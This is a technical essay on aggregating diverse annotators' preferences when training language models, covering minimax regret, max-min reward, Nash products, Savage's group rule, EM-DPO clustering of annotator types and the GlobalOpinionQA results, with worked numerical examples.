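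The difficulty is that much of a group's loss may be impossible to remove. If a type chooses one of two responses with probability p, even a perfect model of that type has an average loss of

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

If a type of annotator chooses one response 55% of the time, a model's average loss on that type is at least 0.688 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If the type chooses it 95% of the time, the minimum is 0.199. Predicting 50% for each response gives a loss of 0.693, so there is almost nothing to learn about the first type, but its loss will always be high.

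Suppose these two types judge the same pair of responses and both lean towards A. The policy with the smallest worst-group loss fits the undecided type exactly. The undecided type's loss is then 0.688, and the decided type's is 0.608, which is three times its minimum but still the lower of the two. Moving the policy towards A would help the decided type but increase the undecided type's loss, and so the worst-group loss. With β = 1 and an even reference policy, the shared policy produces A 55% of the time. The decided type's own policy would produce A 95% of the time, so its regret under the shared policy is 1.18 units. A minimax-regret policy would produce A at least 95% of the time, which would not hurt the undecided type because it also prefers A.

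If two types prefer different responses, the outcome no longer depends on how strong those preferences are. A policy that scores A and B equally has a loss of 0.693 for each type, and any change raises the loss for one of them. The solution therefore stays at the reference policy on that pair, which explains the 50% in the table of results and would hold even if type 2's preference were ten times as strong.

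A natural fix is to subtract from each type's loss the part that no model could remove, and then minimise the largest excess. For the undecided and decided types, this raises A's probability from 55% to 77% and leaves each type with an excess of 0.12 nats. In the two-response example, it lowers A's probability from 50% to 40%. The new target is a kind of minimax regret, but over predictions rather than rewards. It therefore limits the influence of strong preferences, as the pooled fit does. If type 2's gap rises from 6 to 60, A's probability stays at about 40%.

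Ramesh and colleagues address a somewhat different problem, so these faults are less damaging for them. They know each annotator's group and include it in the prompt. A flexible enough policy can then answer each group differently and minimise every group's loss separately, so the groups don't conflict. They find that applying the worst-group rule directly to reward maximisation gives no robustness benefit here, as expected if the policy can already do its best for each group. Extra weight on a badly fitted group can still help when data and model capacity are limited, but a high weight can mean either that the model has failed to learn the group's preferences or that the group's members are undecided. Ramesh and colleagues also warn that their objective may be too conservative and hurt average performance, and they explore a compromise between the two. The conflict returns when annotator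 types are hidden and one policy serves everybody, because the policy can no longer answer each group differently.

### Savage's rule for people who disagree

Savage extended regret from one person's uncertainty to disagreement within a group. In his *group minimax rule*, several people must choose one act together. They share a utility function but hold different beliefs about the facts, as the members of a jury might. Each person's loss is the expected utility, under her own beliefs, of the act she thinks best minus that of the act the group adopts. The group chooses the act that minimizes the largest loss to any member. Chidambaram and colleagues have the same objective, with types in place of people and differences in reward in place of differences in belief.

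Savage offers minimax regret as a rule of thumb that some groups might accept. If the largest regret is small, no member has much to complain about, and anyone who proposes another act must admit that it would leave some member with a regret at least as large.

His example of a good compromise involves Peter and Paul, who must bet together on an election. Peter is certain that 55% voted for the measure, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against it. Before the result comes out, they may look at a random sample of 1,001 ballots. They agree to bet on whichever side leads in the sample. Each believes there is only about a 0.0008 chance that the sample will favor the other side, so the largest loss is about 0.0008, compared with 0.5 without the sample.

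Annotator types cannot reach agreement with such small losses. Peter and Paul both expect the evidence to favour them, but no further evidence will make type 1 value B more than A. In the two-response example the largest loss stays at 1.5, not far below the 2 units that type 1 would lose if the model always chose B. Savage's defence of the rule depends on the largest loss being small, and it may not be small when types have opposed tastes.

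The members of Savage's group also share a utility function, which puts all their losses on one scale. The losses of types with different reward functions are not guaranteed to share a scale.

He also raises his own objection that the rule is "flagrantly undemocratic", since the influence of an opinion doesn't depend on how many people hold it. The type shares dropped out of the two-response example for the same reason. He suggests that averaging the members' losses might be more democratic. He also objects that members might lie about their beliefs to pull the decision their way, and that if nobody has consulted the group, its members can't be expected to stand by a bargain they might have made but didn't. By the 1972 edition, Savage counted minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

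### When an unused response changes the policy

Around 1950, theorists began to judge decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Leonid Hurwicz took his axioms from a discussion paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff. Milnor (1951) compared several criteria by their axioms in *Games Against Nature*. One familiar axiom is that adding an option should not change how a rule ranks the old ones. Minimax regret violates this axiom, and Chernoff objected to the rule for this reason. The chapter on objections in Savage's book also includes the point that the minimax rule does not generate a simple ordering.

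The two-response example needs only one more response to show the problem.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Type 2 | 0 | 6 | −20 |

Without C, the minimax-regret policy gives A 25% of the time. Once C is available, type 1's own policy gives C, so its regret is 4 under A and 6 under B. Type 2 has regrets of 6 under A, 0 under B and 26 under C. The minimax-regret policy now gives A 75% of the time, B 25% of the time and C never, and each type has an expected regret of 4.5. Adding C swaps the probabilities of A and B, even though neither type's preference between A and B has changed and the policy never gives C.

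This looks plainly inconsistent for a single person choosing under uncertainty, but it is less clear for a group. One can argue that C shows how much type 1 is giving up, and that this larger sacrifice justifies giving type 1 more of A. People of type 2 can object that they get a worse result because of a wish the developer was never going to grant. They can add that the rule rewards people for wanting extreme things, or for pretending to, which is close to Savage's worry about lying.

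Max-min reward satisfies the axiom if the reward levels are known, or if the zero is at a fixed reference policy. This advantage disappears if the developer sets each type's worst response to zero. Suppose the third response is D instead of C, and that type 1 likes D no more than B while type 2 puts it 10 units below A. Adding D raises type 2's rewards for A and B to 10 and 16. Max-min reward then gives A all the time instead of 75% of the time, even though it never gives D.

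Milnor's axioms also support max-min reward less than they seem to. Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms single out max-min only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, a rule that ignores those bad states can also satisfy the axioms. They find that the case for minimax regret depends on overlap in a similar way. For annotator types, whether the reward levels overlap depends on constants that the annotators' choices don't determine.

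The most practical reply is to fix the list of responses before computing regrets. If the developer would refuse to let the model produce C, she can also remove it from type 1's own policy, and A's probability returns to 25%. Savage similarly allows an investigator who applies his rule on behalf of a whole profession to leave out opinions that nearly everyone in the field would find absurd. Somebody then has to decide which wishes count, and that decision affects the regrets.

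A language model can in principle produce any text, so the reference policy and β determine which responses matter in practice. Suppose the reference policy gives C once in a million responses and splits the rest evenly between A and B. With β = 1, type 1's own policy gives C about once in 10,000 responses, and the minimax-regret policy gives A 22% of the time, as if C did not exist. With the same annotators and rewards but β = 0.1, type 1's own policy gives C almost every time, and the minimax-regret policy gives A 75% of the time. A developer who uses minimax regret should therefore check whether changing β changes which response the policy favors, and look at the responses the type-specific policies produce before treating their rewards as what each type is owed.

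## Whether the regrets of different groups can be compared

In the two-response example, each type loses 1.5 units of reward under the minimax-regret policy. Those losses are equal only if a unit of reward matters as much to one type as to the other. The annotators' choices don't determine the constant or the unit in each type's reward, and computing regret cancels only the constant.

### Rewards in units of noise

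The Bradley-Terry model seems to settle the unit, because doubling every reward changes the choices it predicts. But those predictions assume that everyone chooses with the same amount of noise. Let Δ_k be type k's true gap, and let s_k be a number that is larger for people who choose more erratically. A more general version of the model is then

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( Δ_k / s_k ).

Doubling both the reward difference Δ_k and the noise scale s_k leaves the choice probability unchanged, so comparisons reveal only their ratio. The standard formula sets s_k to 1 for every group, so the reward it recovers is the true reward divided by the group's noise scale. A group that answers less consistently therefore appears to have weaker preferences.

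If all types are equally noisy, this does no harm. Every estimated regret is then off by the same factor, and the same policy still minimises the largest one. The trouble starts when noise differs between types. Suppose type 1 prefers A by 4 units, type 2 prefers B by 4 units, and type 2's choices are twice as noisy. Type 1 annotators pick A in 98% of comparisons and type 2 annotators pick B in 88%, so the developer estimates the two gaps as 4 and 2. With q as the probability of A, she solves

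4(1 − q) = 2q, which gives q = 2/3,

and believes that each type loses 1.33. Type 2 actually loses 2.67, twice as much as type 1. With the true gaps she would have chosen q = 1/2, and each type would have lost 2. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because they would only measure the 98% and the 88% more precisely.

Other targets go wrong on the same data. If the two types are equally common, maximising average reward means always giving A, and type 2 loses the full 4 units. Max-min reward, with each type's worse response set to zero, favours type 2 too much. It gives A only a third of the time, because noise makes type 2's rewards look small, and type 1 loses 2.67 units.

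Annotators who are tired, hurried or working in a second language may choose erratically, which makes their preferences look weaker. Variety within a type has a similar effect, because pooling strong and weak preferences for the same response understates the average gap. If half of type 2 prefers B by 2 units and the other half by 6, the developer estimates a gap of 2.74 instead of 4. If type 1 prefers A by 4 units, this error raises A's probability from 50% to 59%. The developer decides how many types to look for, and putting two groups into one type can make both seem less concerned.

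The 2024 version of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper discusses the unknown constant but not the unknown unit. Their simulation could not have exposed the problem of the unknown unit, because they gave all three groups equal stakes and the same noise.

One can defend the noise unit. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting the smallest difference in pleasure that a person can notice as equal for everyone. A Bradley-Terry unit is a similar measure, since a gap of 1 always means that the annotator picks the better response 73% of the time. On this view, type 2's stake really is 2, and the developer has made no mistake. But the view also gives more weight to people who notice smaller differences, which is hard to justify, especially when the noise comes from the annotation job. A tired annotator may care as much as a rested one about how the finished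 model answers her. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that training objectives can encode moral commitments nobody intended, and setting s_k to 1 for every type looks like an example.

### What each target has to compare

Amartya Sen, an economist who worked on social choice, classified rules for collective decisions by the comparisons between people that they require. Some rules require comparable *levels*, to determine who is better off. Others require comparable *differences*, to determine whether one person's loss is larger than another's gain. To find out what a rule requires, one can replace each r_k with a_k + b_k r_k, where b_k is positive, and see which changes leave the chosen policy unchanged.

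| Target | The policy stays the same if | What must be comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | all types have the same b | Differences |
| Minimax regret | all types have the same b | Differences |
| Max-min reward | all types have the same a and the same b | Levels |

For a rule that picks a single response with certainty, max-min reward requires only that reward levels be comparable across types. Applying the same increasing function to every type's rewards, even a nonlinear one, doesn't change which type is worst off. But a language model randomises, and a nonlinear function can change which type has the lowest expected reward. To compare levels across all such policies, the developer needs both a common unit and a common zero. Max-min reward then requires strictly more than minimax regret, which needs only comparable differences. If the developer scores each type by its gain over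 the reference policy, the zeros cancel and max-min also needs only comparable differences.

Someone who rejects the utilitarian sum because nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences has the same reason to reject minimax regret.

### Dividing regret by the range

An obvious remedy is to measure each type's regret as a fraction of the most it could lose:

normalised regret of type k = R_k(π) / ( max r_k − min r_k ).

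Multiplying all of a type's rewards by the same number changes the numerator and denominator of its normalised regret by the same factor, so the unit cancels. In the original two-response example, the normalised regrets are 1 − q for type 1 and q for type 2, and the solution moves from q = 0.25 to q = 0.5. When there are only two responses and the two types want opposite ones, the solution is always q = 0.5, even if the annotators' choices show that one type's preference is stronger.

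That corrects the error when the noise is unequal, but creates one if type 2 really cares half as much. The table gives the true regrets of types 1 and 2 under each explanation of the same data.

| | Minimax regret (q = 2/3) | Normalised regret (q = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 is noisier and its stake is 4 | 1.33 and 2.67 | 2 and 2 |
| Type 2 is equally noisy and its stake is 2 | 1.33 and 1.33 | 2 and 1 |

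The three-response example, in which user 1 has rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 and user 2 has 0, 10 and 1, shows how much harm normalising can do. Minimax regret gives response 2 with probability 0.999. Normalised regret lowers this to 0.643 and gives response 3 the rest of the time. If the estimated units are right, user 2's regret rises from 0.01 to 3.21, while user 1's falls from 0.01 to 0.006. User 1 barely minds which response she gets, but normalising gives her the same weight as user 2. Dividing by the range loses much of what minimax regret gained over max-min reward in this example.

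Estimation error makes this worse. Suppose a type is indifferent between A and B, and the dataset contains 100 of its comparisons. Its win rate for A will typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points, which is enough to produce an estimated gap of 0.2. Against a type with a gap of 6, minimax regret would give the indifferent type's apparent favourite 3% of the time, and normalised regret would give it half the time. If the estimated gap happened to be exactly zero, the range would also be zero, and the developer would have to leave the type out. She could add a fixed amount to every range so that tiny ranges count for less, but this amount must mean the same for every type, which again requires a common unit.

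The range also depends on the worst response, which ordinary regret ignores. In the previous section, type 1 likes response D no more than B, and type 2 puts it 10 units below A. Adding D to the original two-response example widens type 2's range from 6 to 16. This makes type 2's losses smaller relative to its range and raises the probability of A from 50% to 73%, although the policy never gives D. Dividing each type's regret by what it could gain over the reference policy avoids this problem. But if the reference policy gives every response equal probability, the nearly indifferent user still gets full weight, and response 2 in the three-response example gets a probability of 0.587.

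### Multiplying gains

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, study a different way to remove the unit. They estimate a reward function for each of M known parties and choose the policy with the largest product of gains,

Π_m ( r_m − r_m⁰ ),

where r_m⁰ is the party's reward from its worst response to the prompt. They suggest the reward from a reference policy as an alternative. This is John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. Doubling one party's rewards doubles the product for every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

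The product belongs to a family of welfare functions that also includes the sum and, as a limiting case, a version of max-min. Zhong and colleagues report that within this family only the sum is independent of where each person's zero lies, and only the product is independent of each person's scale. Subtracting r_m⁰ makes the product independent of both.

In the case with unequal noise, the product is largest at q = 1/2, which is also the choice under normalised regret. This requires a randomised policy. Zhong and colleagues look for a deterministic one, which here would leave one type with no gain and the product at zero, whichever response it gave. Maximising the product does much better than normalised regret in the three-response example, where it leads to response 2 with probability 0.944. Moving from response 3 to response 2 halves user 1's reward but multiplies user 2's by ten, and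 a product responds to proportional changes. User 1 ends up with 53% of her best reward and user 2 with 95%. Under a convexity condition, which randomising satisfies, maximising the product guarantees each party at least 1/M of its largest possible gain.

The weak point is now the choice of zero. If the zero is the reward from an even reference policy instead of the worst response, the probability of response 2 falls from 0.944 to 0.648. Adding D to the two-response example raises A's probability from 50% to 100%. Using the worst response as the zero also creates a statistical problem, because Zhong and colleagues' error bounds for the product and for max-min depend on how well the data cover each party's worst response, while their bound for the sum does not. Their bounds also assume that the parties' reward vectors have roughly similar lengths, which very unequal noise would violate.

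Zhong and colleagues cite an experiment by Bakker and colleagues (2022) in which the sum, the product and max-min led to similar average ratings and similar outcomes for the most dissenting participants. They attribute the similarity to the particular data and note that the experiment did not address the question of zeros. The result still suggests that the choice of rule may matter less in practice than in examples with directly opposed types.

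### Ranking policies instead of measuring rewards

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) avoid comparing the sizes of different agents' rewards. They consider agents whose reward functions a developer infers from their behaviour. Multiplying an agent's rewards by a positive number leaves her best policy unchanged, so even a developer who observes her optimal behaviour perfectly can't determine the scale of her rewards. Yet doubling one agent's rewards can change which policy maximises the sum of all agents' rewards. Alamdari and colleagues conclude that a good method should give the same answer whatever the scales.

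A policy is *q-quantile fair* if every agent likes it at least as much as a fraction q of all possible policies, measured by volume in the space of policies. The method Alamdari and colleagues prefer chooses a policy with the largest possible q. They prove that some policy always achieves a q of at least 1/e, or about 37%, regardless of how many agents there are or how much they disagree. No higher figure holds in every case.

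For two opposed types and two responses, the method gives each response half the time. In the three-response example, it gives response 2 with probability 0.573, and each user prefers the result to 84% of all mixtures of the three responses. User 1's near-indifference again has no effect, because a ranking contains no information about it.

Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules on a simulated problem in which an inspector can visit one of five warehouses at a time and the agents care about different warehouses. They drew the scale of each agent's penalties for incidents at random. The results for five agents, one per warehouse, include two measures based on returns that run from 0 to 1 for each agent. A Gini index of 0 means that all agents do equally well.

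| Rule | Gini index | Geometric mean of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Max-min return | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Highest smallest quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

When ten agents each cared about a random set of warehouses, the differences were smaller, with Gini indices of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.06. The experiment confirms that the sum and max-min are sensitive to scale. It can't establish that this sensitivity is a fault, because the scales were random by design and the measures of success had already put every agent on the same range. If an agent with large penalties really had more at stake, favouring her might be right. The experiment also didn't include minimax regret.

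The method would need changes to suit a language model. A policy drawn evenly from all possible policies would mostly produce gibberish, so every type would prefer any sensible policy to nearly all of them, and the fractions would all be close to 1. Alamdari and colleagues also say that going beyond thousands of agents, states and actions needs better algorithms. A developer could instead count how many of the reference policy's responses each type ranks lower, but this too would discard any difference in how much the types care.

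### Whether other data could fix the unit

How much the unit matters depends on the case. In the original two-response example, type 2's estimated gap is three times type 1's. If either type could be up to twice as noisy as the other, minimax regret would give A a probability between 14% and 40%, so B would remain the more common response. Type 1 would have to be three times as noisy as type 2 for the two responses to be equally likely. If a plausible difference in noise would reverse the result, the developer needs another kind of evidence.

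Asking the same person the same question twice can separate variety within a type from noise in each person's choices, but it can't distinguish a weak preference from carelessness, because both lead people to contradict themselves. Ratings can help. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) extends DPO to use them alongside comparisons, even when some ratings are noisy or missing. If both types rate their favourite response 4 points above the other, but type 2's choices imply a gap half as large, the most likely explanation is that type 2 chooses more erratically. This assumes that a point on the scale means the same to both types. People who stretch their opinions to fill a ten-point scale are in effect dividing them by their own range, which brings back the problem of the nearly indifferent user. Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" have the same weakness,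 and annotators can exaggerate them.

Response times can distinguish haste from indifference. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until the balance reaches a threshold. If v is the strength of her preference, a is the threshold and the noise in the evidence is 1, then the log-odds of her choosing the better option are 2av, and her average decision time is (a/v) · tanh(av).

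| | Preference v | Threshold a | Log-odds | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.93 |
| Type 2, if hasty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.76 |
| Type 2, if it cares half as much | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3.05 |

The two versions of type 2 make the same choices, but one takes four times as long as the other. When annotators read responses several paragraphs long, differences in reading speed may outweigh this difference in time. The model also sets the noise in the evidence to 1 for everybody, which applies the Bradley-Terry assumption to the evidence behind a choice instead of the choice itself.

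A developer could also include comparisons that she has reason to think all types care about equally, such as a correct answer against an obviously wrong one. If type 2's estimated reward gap on these pairs is half of type 1's, she can double type 2's estimated rewards elsewhere. Moderately difficult pairs would help, because the size of a gap is hard to estimate from win rates near 100%. The correction works only if annotators are as noisy on these pairs as on the contested ones, and the developer must still judge whether the types have equal stakes in them.

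## Learning annotator types with expectation-maximisation

The regret calculations so far require the developer to know each type's reward function. In practice she knows which annotator made each choice, but not any annotator's type. She could fit a policy to each type if she knew who belonged to it, and with those policies she could work out which type best explains each annotator's choices. Expectation-maximisation (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin set out in general form in 1977, starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations. Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to DPO and call the result EM-DPO.

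### The model of the data

In the model of K hidden types with shares η_k, an annotator's choices are independent of one another once her type is fixed. The probability of everything annotator i chose is then

Σ_k η_k Π_j P_k(c_ij),

where P_k(c_ij) is the probability that a member of type k would make her j-th choice.

The product is why the developer needs to record who made each choice. Without annotator identities, the developer would have to treat each comparison as coming from a new person. Each product would then have a single factor, and the sum would be the averaged choice probability that the pooled fit already reproduces. Even with identities, the data may not determine the types, which the next section discusses.

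The model also assumes that each prompt is equally likely for every annotator type. This is reasonable when a company assigns prompts to paid annotators at random, but doubtful when people write their own, because programmers and poets, for example, ask different questions and may also like different answers.

### One round of EM-DPO

The E-step takes the current shares and policies as given and calculates the probability that annotator i belongs to type k:

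γ_ik = η_k Π_j P_k(c_ij) / Σ_l η_l Π_j P_l(c_ij).

P_k for a pair of responses is the logistic function of the difference between their implicit rewards under π_k, as in DPO. For a choice among three or more responses, the probability of the winner is the exponential of its implicit reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the responses.

Suppose there are two equally common types, and an annotator has made three choices.

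| | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under type 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.336 |
| Probability under type 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.072 |

She belongs to type 1 with probability 0.336 / (0.336 + 0.072) = 0.82. The third choice has no effect, because both types make it equally often. The full formula also includes the probability of each prompt under each type, which cancels here only because we assume it is the same for all types. If one of her prompts were twice as common among type 2 annotators, the correct probability would be 0.70.

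The M-step then updates the shares and the policies. The best new shares maximise Σ_i Σ_k γ_ik log η_k subject to adding up to one, and the solution is a plain average over the n annotators:

η_k = (1/n) Σ_i γ_ik.

If type 1's share increases to 60%, the annotator's probability of belonging to type 1 rises to 0.875 in the next round, even if the policies stay the same.

For the policies, the developer minimises a weighted DPO loss for each type,

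−Σ_i γ_ik Σ_j log P_k(c_ij).

The annotator's three comparisons have weight 0.82 in type 1's loss and 0.18 in type 2's. The developer can train each policy on its own unless the policies share some parameters, in which case she has to train them together.

Chidambaram and colleagues include the factor β in the implicit rewards in their appendix but omit it from the algorithm in their main text. Omitting it everywhere is equivalent to setting β to 1. Omitting it only from the E-step would cause larger errors, because with policies tuned at β = 0.1, the value in their experiments, all the log-odds would be multiplied by ten. A choice probability of 0.8 would become 0.999999, and the annotator's probability of belonging to type 1 would rise from 0.82 to 0.999996.

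### What EM guarantees

Write a_k for η_k Π_j P_k(c_ij), the type-k term in the probability of one annotator's choices. For any weights q_k that add up to one,

log Σ_k a_k ≥ Σ_k q_k log( a_k / q_k ),

with equality when the q_k are the E-step probabilities. The E-step therefore makes the two sides equal, and the M-step raises the right side, summed over annotators. The left side, the log-likelihood of the data, can't fall. The M-step doesn't have to find the best policies for this to hold, as long as it improves them. Training a language model by gradient descent on small batches usually does so, but not with certainty. Chidambaram and colleagues run five rounds, each with one pass through the data, and nothing guarantees that five are enough.

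Even if the likelihood never falls, the algorithm can still converge to a poor solution. As printed, it starts with K identical copies of the reference policy and gives each type an equal share. Every annotator then belongs to every type with probability 1/K, so all the copies are trained on the same data with the same weights. Unless randomness in training makes them differ, the developer ends up with K copies of the pooled fit.

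Chidambaram and colleagues start EM from groups found with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They acknowledge that EM is sensitive to its starting point and may converge to a saddle point, and they suggest annotators' demographics or a language model's judgement as alternative starts. Their K-means baseline represents each response as an embedding, a numerical summary of its meaning, and groups annotators by the average embedding of the responses they preferred. These groups could partly reflect the topics annotators happened to receive. A developer can run EM from several starts and keep the solution with the highest likelihood, but each extra start requires another full round of training.

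### Soft and hard assignment

EM-DPO is *soft*, because an annotator can belong partly to several types. *Hard* methods put each annotator entirely in the type that fits her best. Chakraborty and colleagues do this to learn the reward functions for their max-min policy. They assign each person to the reward model under which her choices are jointly most probable, retrain each model on the people assigned to it, and repeat. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use the same principle with DPO to give each cluster of users its own model. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) also assigns each annotator to a single cluster.

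Chakraborty and colleagues' assignment rule does not account for the type shares. If type 1 made up only 10% of the population, the annotator with three choices would belong to it with probability 0.34. The rule would still assign her to type 1, because the likelihood of her choices is 0.336 under type 1 and 0.072 under the other type. Small types can therefore end up with many annotators who belong to large ones.

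Hard assignment can also distort the rewards, and therefore the minimax-regret policy. Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, and each annotator compares A and B on three similar prompts. Type 1 annotators choose A 90% of the time and type 2 annotators choose it 30% of the time. Hard assignment converges to two clusters, one containing the annotators who chose A at least twice and the other containing everyone else.

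| | True value | Hard assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of type 1 | 50% | 59% |
| Type 1's gap in favour of A | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| Type 2's gap in favour of B | 0.85 | 1.44 |
| Probability of A under minimax regret | 72% | 58% |

About 22% of type 2 annotators choose A at least twice by chance and are put in the wrong cluster. Those who remain make type 2's preference look stronger than it is. The developer then gives type 2 too much weight, and type 1 loses 0.92 units instead of 0.61. Recruiting more annotators wouldn't correct this. Soft assignment has no such bias, because with unlimited annotators the true values maximise the likelihood of the data, although EM still has to find them.

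More comparisons per person help. With 32 each, hard assignment would place almost everybody in this example correctly, but this works only when the types are quite different. If type 1 annotators choose A 60% of the time and type 2 annotators 40%, then 9% of type 1 annotators will choose B in most of their 32 comparisons.

Park and colleagues prove an upper bound on users' average loss under hard clustering. One part of the bound grows with the number of clusters and shrinks with the number of comparisons per person, but adding more people does not shrink it. Another part measures how much users differ from the rest of their cluster, and it falls as the number of clusters rises. An upper bound can't show that hard clustering does badly, but this one suggests that more comparisons per person would be useful.

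The practical algorithm begins by choosing K users at random and training one policy on each user's choices. This keeps the policies from starting out identical, but two of them often start with users of the same type. With four types that make up 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% of a large population, four random users would include one of each only 8% of the time.

Hard assignment has worked in an easy case. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 60 training users, split evenly between two sets of preferences, and their method had clustered all of them correctly after the fourth round. Ignoring the groups' shares did no harm because the split was even, and each group had explicit instructions about what to prefer.

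### Mixtures that hide something else

Some newer methods use EM or a close relative of it with a hidden variable other than the annotator's type. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) also fits several policies with soft weights, but its E-step calculates a separate set of weights for each comparison, whoever made it. In the example with three choices, this gives probabilities for type 1 of 0.73, 0.64 and 0.50, whereas EM-DPO combines the choices into a single probability of 0.82.

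One comparison carries little information about an annotator's type, and the weights hardly separated in Bohne and colleagues' experiment. They tuned GPT-2 on film reviews that they had labelled by sentiment, informativeness or grammar. The average weights of the three components started at a third each and ended at about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, although Bohne and colleagues call this a clear separation. The mixture beat ordinary DPO on sentiment (0.654 against 0.610) and grammar (0.241 against 0.216) but lost on informativeness (0.326 against 0.363).

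In the MoE-DPO variant, the mixture weights depend on the prompt, which suits hidden differences between tasks. On a mixture of film and book reviews, MoE-DPO raised the sentiment score from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. Prompt-dependent weights don't suit annotator types under the assumptions of EM-DPO, because a prompt assigned at random contains no information about who receives it. The weights can also depend on data about the user, if the developer has any. A poster by Bohne, Polak and colleagues, *Mixture of Experts-Direct Preference Optimization*, describes a test closer to annotator types, in which GPT-4 simulated four kinds of user, each valuing one of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following. Llama 3.2 1B tuned with MoE-DPO achieved higher win rates, with GPT-4o as the judge.

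*RE-PO* (2025) treats disagreement as error. It assumes one correct preference and gives each annotator i a reliability ρ_i. If the shared model gives her choice probability p, the likelihood of the choice is

ρ_i p + (1 − ρ_i)(1 − p).

The E-step estimates the probability that each label is correct, and each annotator's new reliability is the average of these estimates over her labels. This is sensible for careless annotators. But if the shared model settles on A in the two-response example, type 2 annotators, who almost always choose B, will get a reliability near zero. When an annotator's reliability is below one half, the formula counts her vote for B as evidence for A, so the minority's consistent preference would add support to the majority's.

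*Users as Annotators* (2025) applies EM to a model of user behaviour whose hidden variables can be continuous. When they are, the E-step may require numerical approximation, such as random sampling. With K types, the E-step is always a short sum, which is one practical reason to accept the simplification that people fall into discrete types.

### Choosing the number of types

Chidambaram and colleagues admit that real preferences probably lie on a continuum, so there may be no true number of types, K. The choice of K still affects the regrets, since merging groups can make their preferences look weaker. Using too many types leaves less data for each policy.

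Chidambaram and colleagues chose K = 4 for both datasets by testing different values on validation data from each known group. The reward margin, the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses, either peaked at four or rose only slightly beyond it. Accuracy showed no trend across values of K. Developers who don't know their annotators' types have no validation data sorted by group, so the paper suggests they collect many choices from a small but diverse set of users.

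The procedure chose four types for both datasets, which was correct for the first, but the second contained only three simulated personalities. Part of the problem is the score, which rates each group by the policy in the ensemble that suits it best. Adding a policy can't lower this score, so it does little to prevent choosing too many types. A better test is the likelihood that the whole mixture assigns to new annotators' choices, which can fall when extra types fit only noise.

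Memory and computing time also limit K. Memory grows in proportion to K, and computing time grows at least as fast because more types may need more rounds. Soft assignment takes more computing than hard assignment because it trains every policy on every comparison, rather than using each comparison for only one policy. One DPO run took Chidambaram and colleagues about 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors. At that rate, training four policies once per round for five rounds would take about five hours. Bohne and colleagues reduce the memory and computing needed by sharing one network among all the policies and giving each its own final layer. In their film-review test, however, three separate models did better than the shared network on all three qualities, with the largest gap on grammar (0.465 against 0.241).

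### The GlobalOpinionQA test

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the clustering on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national survey results on politics, religion, economics and related topics. They simulated 1,500 training users, with 15% from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each user answered 32 questions, giving 48,000 comparisons. They used another 400 users for testing and Mistral 7B as the base model.

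The simulation draws each user's answers from the survey frequencies for that user's country. In Mexico, 84% of respondents supported using the army against drug traffickers, 13% opposed it, and 3% gave no opinion. The simulation takes the drawn answer as the preferred response and picks another answer at random as the rejected one. Support therefore wins 87% of comparisons with opposition, as in a Bradley-Terry model with a gap of log(84/13) = 1.87.

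This set-up suits EM-DPO very well because annotators from the same country share one reward function and their answers to different questions are independent, as the model requires. But real Mexicans who oppose using the army probably also agree with one another on other issues, so EM applied to real answers might find political types that cut across countries.

The test questions also appeared in training, with different wording. GPT-4 wrote ten rephrasings of each question, and the researchers used eight of the eleven versions for training and three for validation and testing. The results therefore show how well the policies learned each country's opinions on these questions, but not whether they can predict its opinions on new ones.

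In the table, accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward.

| | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward margin** | | | | |
| Pooled DPO | 0.61 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| K-means, then DPO | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| DPO with known countries | 0.73 | 1.30 | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| EM-DPO | 0.85 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.62 |
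| **Accuracy (%)** | | | | |
| Pooled DPO | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| K-means, then DPO | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| DPO with known countries | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |

EM-DPO has a larger margin than pooled DPO in all four countries. Its accuracy is higher for Britain and Pakistan but lower for Indonesia and Mexico, and its average across the four is less than half a point higher. If each accuracy was measured on 256 examples, the number in the paper's list of settings, its standard error is nearly 3 points, about as large as the biggest accuracy difference between the two methods.

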